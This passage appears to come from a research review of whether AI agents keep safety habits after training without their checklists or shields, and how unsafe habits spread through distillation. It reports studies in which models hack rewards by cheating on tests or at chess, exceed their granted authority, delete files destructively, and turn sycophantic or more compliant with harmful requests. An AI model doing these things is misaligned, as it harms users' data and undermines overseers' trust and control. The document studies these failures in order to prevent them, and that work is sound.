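| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The prompts' effects varied widely. Inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the hidden states, because Kwon and colleagues used the network layer with the highest correlation. The results are also correlational, so they don't show that the similar state causes the behaviour. Still, a developer with access to her agent's weights could compare its hidden states in the minimal harness with those from training. A large difference would be a reason to test the agent more thoroughly before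 removing the checklist.

### Varying the prompts

The simplest remedy is to vary the prompt. When Riché and Warncke replaced one fixed prompt with rephrasings, often thousands of them, the wanted trait usually returned, at least in part. In most experiments the unwanted trait returned too. That is a serious problem for inoculation, but less of one for a developer whose training runs all show careful behaviour. If some runs contain bad habits, those will spread along with the good ones.

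Training on reworded checklists could teach an agent to check whenever it sees anything like a checklist, because every version calls for a check. The effect of varying the prompts depends on whether the right behaviour changes with them. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which studies skill rather than safety, describes a card game in which the prompt states the value of the face cards. Training with several sets of values made the model better at following new ones. A developer who wants the agent to check regardless of its instructions needs instead to train the same careful behaviour under many unrelated prompts and with no prompt.

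Training on a single template doesn't always tie a behaviour to that template. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned from one template to produce random samples with requested probabilities. Every trained model did better with its worst rewording of the prompt than its original version did with its best. However, every version of the prompt still described the task, so this was an easier test than removing the instruction.

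Training a model on runs in many formats does not guarantee that its performance will be independent of format. *DCAS* (2026) reports that a coding model trained this way scored 50.8% in Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

### Showing the behaviour without its prompt

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that ordinary inoculation does not specify how a model should behave without the inoculation prompt, because no training example shows it. Their method, stratified inoculation, supplies the missing examples. It keeps the inoculation prompt on examples that have both the wanted and unwanted traits, and uses other prompts for a small set of clean examples that have only the wanted trait. When the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters, the other prompts included a request to be supportive, a fact about snow leopards, and an instruction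 to use lower case.

In the main version, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and training repeated them until they filled 25% of the places. In a training set of 5,000, 250 distinct clean examples would fill 1,250 places. In all six experiments, the models showed the unwanted trait less often than with ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition explained only part of the gain, since repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt worked less well.

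Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested how much variety the clean examples needed. Using one neutral prompt for all of them restored the wanted trait about as well as using varied prompts, but varied prompts were better at keeping the unwanted trait away. The first result is more relevant to a safety habit. It suggests that a fairly small share of careful runs without the checklist could help a lot, even if most runs still contain it. SkillCore used a similar mixture of edited and intact runs. Such a mixture might also preserve the agent's ability to use a checklist when it has one.

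The method depends on keeping the unwanted trait out of the clean examples. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed faulty examples in with the clean ones, the trait spread, whereas inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. A developer should therefore inspect the runs without the checklist most closely, because a careless deletion in one of them would teach the agent to be careless by default. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained only by imitation and did not test whether the effect survives later reinforcement learning.

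### Copying behaviour between contexts

Consistency training teaches a model to treat two versions of a prompt alike when they should get the same answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer a plain prompt, then trained it to give the same answer when the prompt also contained a leading question or a jailbreak. Another version trains the model to match its internal activity on the plain prompt instead of its words. Both versions made the model less susceptible to leading questions and jailbreaks.

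Gautam and Shah (2026) used the method to repair inoculated models. After training on dangerous sports advice, three models were almost never misaligned without the inoculation prompt, but gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with it. Gautam and Shah collected about 200 answers that each model gave without the prompt, then trained it to give the same answers with the prompt. One pass through this data cut misalignment under the prompt by 96% to 100%, while training on 200 ordinary instructions instead removed only part of it. The repair also worked for paraphrases of the prompt. After training on medical or financial advice, however, a direct request to be malicious still produced more harmful answers than the other prompts did.

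To make a checklist unnecessary, the developer would delete it from the prompt and train the agent to behave as it did with the checklist. If she instead trained the agent with the checklist to behave as it did without it, she would teach it to ignore the checklist.

Consistency training copies whatever the target contains, including its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of the method on models they had deliberately given a fault. Matching internal activity cut cheating for reward by an average of 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8. The sycophantic models were already sycophantic on plain prompts, so training reinforced the fault. The average effect on sycophancy was close to zero in instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the products people use. On a separate test of harmful requests, compliance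 rose in 489 of 494 runs, from a mean score of 0.003 to 0.113. The disk-cleaning agent still makes bad deletions in 5% of runs with the checklist, and consistency training would copy those unless the developer removed them.

### Training on the model's own answers

Training a model on answers it wrote itself (on-policy data) helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the wrong answers, 21.6% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and misalignment disappeared under two similar prompts. In a parallel experiment, training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

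Including written reasoning in the training examples helped too, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the original prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. When Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, misalignment still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning text itself accounts for a small part of the drop.

These results may be less encouraging for safety habits than they look. The answers a model writes under a prompt are already likely under that prompt, so training on them with the prompt in place changes the model little. This limits the damage when the trait is bad, but it would also limit what an agent learns from its own careful runs if the checklist stays in the input. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by keeping the checklist out of the student's input.

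### An agent without its reminders

Tu and Tu ran a rare test of a safety habit in an agent. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on 1,500 tasks involving a command line and other tools, and penalised it for using more authority than a task needed. The prompt contained reminders about this limit throughout training. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task without exceeding the limit.

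| Prompt at test time | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with reminders | 61.65 | 97.63 |
| Reminders removed | 60.92 | 97.63 |
| One short line | 57.95 | 97.39 |

The trained agent did just as well without the reminders, so keeping text in the training prompt doesn't always tie behaviour to it. But the reminders had raised the original model's score by less than a point, so they could have accounted for little of its success in training. The agent seems to have learned from the penalties instead. Much of the improvement was in task skill, because the original model exceeded its authority in only 3.88% of runs. The trained model succeeded while exceeding its authority in 0.73% of runs with the full prompt and 1.46% with the short one, or about 12 and 24 runs out of 1,648. Tu and Tu report these results for the best of three training runs. The other two reached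 about 86% with the full prompt.

The habit was more closely tied to the kind of task. On ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark where ordinary tools fail temporarily and more powerful ones are available, the original agent used excessive authority in 45.2% of cases and the trained agent in 45.0%. When the prompt explained the need for restraint, the rates fell to 41.2% and 37.9%, respectively. Training made the agent respond better to the instruction but did not make it more restrained without it.

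Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of the benchmark. Its rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. Developers who remove the checklist from training runs should therefore also vary the tools, folders and types of failure, and then test the agent on a kind of task that was not in its training.

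## Does safety in the weights last, and can unsafe habits be distilled with it?

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it to behave safely, and the later training can undo some of its safe behaviour. In one experiment with simulated tools, agents kept about 84% of their safety gains after further training. In another, training on ordinary agent tasks made every model carry out more harmful requests. Distillation can also pass on bad habits that don't show in the training data. A teacher model inclined to delete files passed that tendency to its student through short plans that contained no deletions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models in simulations or chat, and none of it comes from agents trained on runs with a safety checklist or shield.

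### Helpfulness training after safety training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. One language model acts as the agent, another makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, and a third grades the run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, the user's disk is almost full, and the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important files.

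The four small open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety from the start, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less safe when trained to be helpful. Because of the low scores, Plaut trained them for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards. The method, direct preference optimisation, takes two runs of the same task and makes the better-graded one more probable relative to the other. Plaut kept half the tasks for testing and used a different grader for them than in training.

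The table averages the scores over the four models and both graders, for the setting that let training change the models most.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

Plaut measures persistence against the models trained only for helpfulness, which gives (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 0.84.

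The table also shows why the paper's title says "may". Helpfulness training alone did not change helpfulness, so it was a weak test of whether safety lasts. Plaut doubts that this training was simply ineffective but hasn't ruled that out. Where it did raise helpfulness, the effect on safety varied. With one grader's data, Phi 4 gained 0.40 points of helpfulness in the second stage and lost 0.51 of safety, while with the other grader's data, Llama 3.1 gained 0.39 and lost no safety.

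Some of the safety that lasted may be inaction. An agent that refuses a task usually gets full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, and safety training cut the average helpfulness score by a third. But training also clearly improved some behaviour. The original Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose when asked to increase a patient's diabetes medicine, while the safety-trained version asked the user for one. Training on both scores didn't produce agents that were both safe and helpful, although the training data included runs by such agents.

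### Ordinary practice at agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) studied a more common kind of later training. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless web or programming tasks, then tested them on harmless and harmful requests. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning for five of their eight comparisons.

| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
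|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2 → 22 | 33 → 64 | 26 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3 → 7 | 49 → 60 | 3 → 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

After fine-tuning, the models carried out more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons and refused fewer in six. Part of the increase probably comes from greater skill, since an agent that can hardly use a website can't do much harm on one. But Llama carried out many more harmful code tasks even though its success on harmless ones didn't change.

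Hahm and colleagues trace the loss of safety to the first few tokens of a response. When asked to buy cocaine, the original Llama most often began with "I", as in "I can't help with that". The fine-tuned agent began 99% of its responses with the symbol that opens a comment in its action format, and then clicked on the product category.

The proposed remedy is to insert a sentence at the start of the agent's response. Another language model proposes candidates, and a program keeps the one that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This raised refusals by an average of 66 points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. Starting the response with "I can't" made Llama refuse every harmful web task but halved its success on harmless ones.

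The inserted sentence is itself a small scaffold. It doesn't change the weights, so the refusals would disappear if it were removed. But it works only because the fine-tuned model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Without the sentence, the model tends not to use this ability, just as OpenAI's models could report missing files but tended not to without instructions.

These results don't contradict Plaut's, because Hahm and colleagues tested whether agents refuse harmful requests, while Plaut mostly tested whether they take care with legitimate ones. The later training also differed. Imitating demonstrations gave Hahm's agents a new way to begin every response, whereas Plaut's helpfulness training changed little. A developer who teaches her disk-cleaning agent new skills will probably use training closer to imitation, so I expect the agent to lose more of its safe behaviour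 than Plaut's 84% suggests. To test this directly, one could fine-tune Plaut's safety-trained agents on ordinary successful runs and count how often they still ask before acting.

### Borrowing safety from pretraining

Safety might last longer if a model learned it earlier. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, the 1.7-billion-parameter model SafeLM learned from risky web pages that its developers had rewritten as safer versions, refusals or educational articles. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in chat whether an ordinary model could acquire SafeLM's robustness through distillation.

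Every model in the table also had the same conventional safety training. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
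| Student, no distillation | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Student copying SafeLM's answers | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Student writing answers, SafeLM grading each token | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

The two distilled students looked equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards about three times as many harmful requests succeeded against the one that had copied answers. A developer should therefore test safety again after the next round of training, not only immediately after distillation.

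Shang and colleagues attribute the copying student's weaker results to a common problem with imitation, since SafeLM never corrected that student's own mistakes. Where the original student would have written a harmful word, on-policy training made that word almost as improbable as it was for SafeLM, while copying had much less effect. The two methods also minimised divergence in different directions, so who wrote the answers may not explain the whole gap.

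The протection also depended on the teacher. On-policy training with a conventionally safety-trained teacher gave none, and 15.8% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. With SafeLM as the teacher, larger students from the Llama family gained less: about 12% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 17% to 19% without distillation. The advantage disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher tested, and nobody has tried this with agents.

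### A teacher inclined to delete files

Distillation can pass on dangerous habits too. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, using a habit very similar to the disk-cleaning example.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as reading files or writing reports. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove", "wipe" or "clean". Across three repetitions, 64, 245 and 127 plans survived. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the surviving plans, then tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as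 dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

Two control students learned from other teachers. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the original 150 tasks in the same format, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Dang and colleagues tested the students both on writing a single plan and on acting in an environment where they could investigate and their tool calls took effect.

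| Agent | Single plan: destructive action first | Executed calls: destructive action first | Executed calls: something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that some of the single-plan effect does not come from the teacher's habit. Training on short plans teaches a student to commit to one action immediately, and that action is sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate first, the control students mostly behaved like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive action first about 20 percentage points more often than the control students did.

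The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the three students' single-plan rates were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A more realistic test on TerminalBench measured a different habit, giving every user full access to a file. The student did this in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be noise.

Having a second language model check the surviving plans didn't help. It removed one in 1,200, and the students' average rate was no lower. Dang and colleagues couldn't find how the habit was passed on. The surviving plans used milder tools than the reversible-action teacher's plans, so copying the visible choices should have made the student more cautious. The filter may have added information, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and so changed which tasks were left. But larger models inherited the habit even when the filter kept most of their data.

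The students still nearly always complied when the prompt forbade destruction. But their default behaviour changed when nobody had told them what to do, and that default is what matters once a checklist is gone.

### Does the teacher have to share the student's base model?

There is a mathematical reason to expect stronger transfer between copies of one model. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes its bad habit. On an input x, their outputs differ by roughly J(x)δ, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

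Δθ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δθ = η ‖J(x)δ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, however harmless, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's changes. The argument doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular habit, and it doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights.

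Experiments suggest that a shared base model helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number sequences to pass preferences for animals from teacher models to students. Among versions of Pythia, a small model, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher beat every control. Only 19% did when the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, and the typical gain among those was under 1 point, compared with 35 for students with the same base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for larger models. A Qwen teacher's preference for cats showed up in 57% to 80% of a Qwen student's answers but only a few per cent of a Llama student's.

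There is only weak evidence that unsafe habits pass between agents from different model families. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans, the student's destructive rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. But training on the random-task teacher's plans had raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points in the same kind of test, so the format of the plans could explain the whole increase.

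On-policy distillation doesn't remove the risk. When Tang and colleagues used it, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Reinforcement learning may not remove it either, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through the scores a judge model gives.

More complex habits can also spread. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a model's internal activity so that it cheated at computer chess, then trained a copy of the original model on number sequences the altered one had generated. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. In a separate test between model families, an improved ability to count letters didn't transfer.

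### Safe-looking runs behind a shield

Suppose the developer's teacher agent was trained behind a hook, with a reward for finishing quickly, and became reckless. It tries to delete "old_builds" without checking, the hook blocks the call, and the agent then asks the user. The developer cuts the blocked call from the record, and the rest looks like good conduct. The agent's recklessness may still have affected which folders it looked at, how many it checked and how soon it stopped. A student trained on many such runs might inherit that recklessness and then work without the hook. This is an inference from the deletion experiment, and no one has tested it with a shield.

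The closest test used a prompt instead. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave a model a prompt that encouraged cheating on the tests and asked it to solve programming problems. They threw out every solution that cheated and trained models on the honest ones with the prompt removed. GPT-4o then cheated more than before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less, but every model cheated more than it did when trained with the prompt left in.

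The training set had only 146 examples, and the signal was partly visible in them. Half of the written reasoning mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. The result still matters for scaffolded data, because deleting a prompt before training can move its influence into the weights, whether the prompt was good or bad.

This risk is lower when a developer uses her own unmodified agent, with the checklist added, as the teacher. Teacher and student then have the same weights, so the teacher has no hidden habits that the student lacks. The risk is higher when the teacher has had other training, especially if it was built on the same base model as the student. Sharing a base model is also attractive because it can save money. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, which explores using distillation to remove misalignment, notes that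 copying skills learned through reinforcement learning is especially cheap when the student is the original base model.

Choosing the teacher carefully is probably more useful than filtering its runs. A high rate of refused calls in the hook's log is a reason to reject all of the teacher's runs, including the clean ones. A teacher's caution may also pass to its student. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, the student of the teacher that preferred reversible actions chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model, though the filtered data still contained examples of such actions for it to copy. After training, the developer should test her student without the hook, on disposable disks and with requests that neither ask for a deletion nor forbid one.
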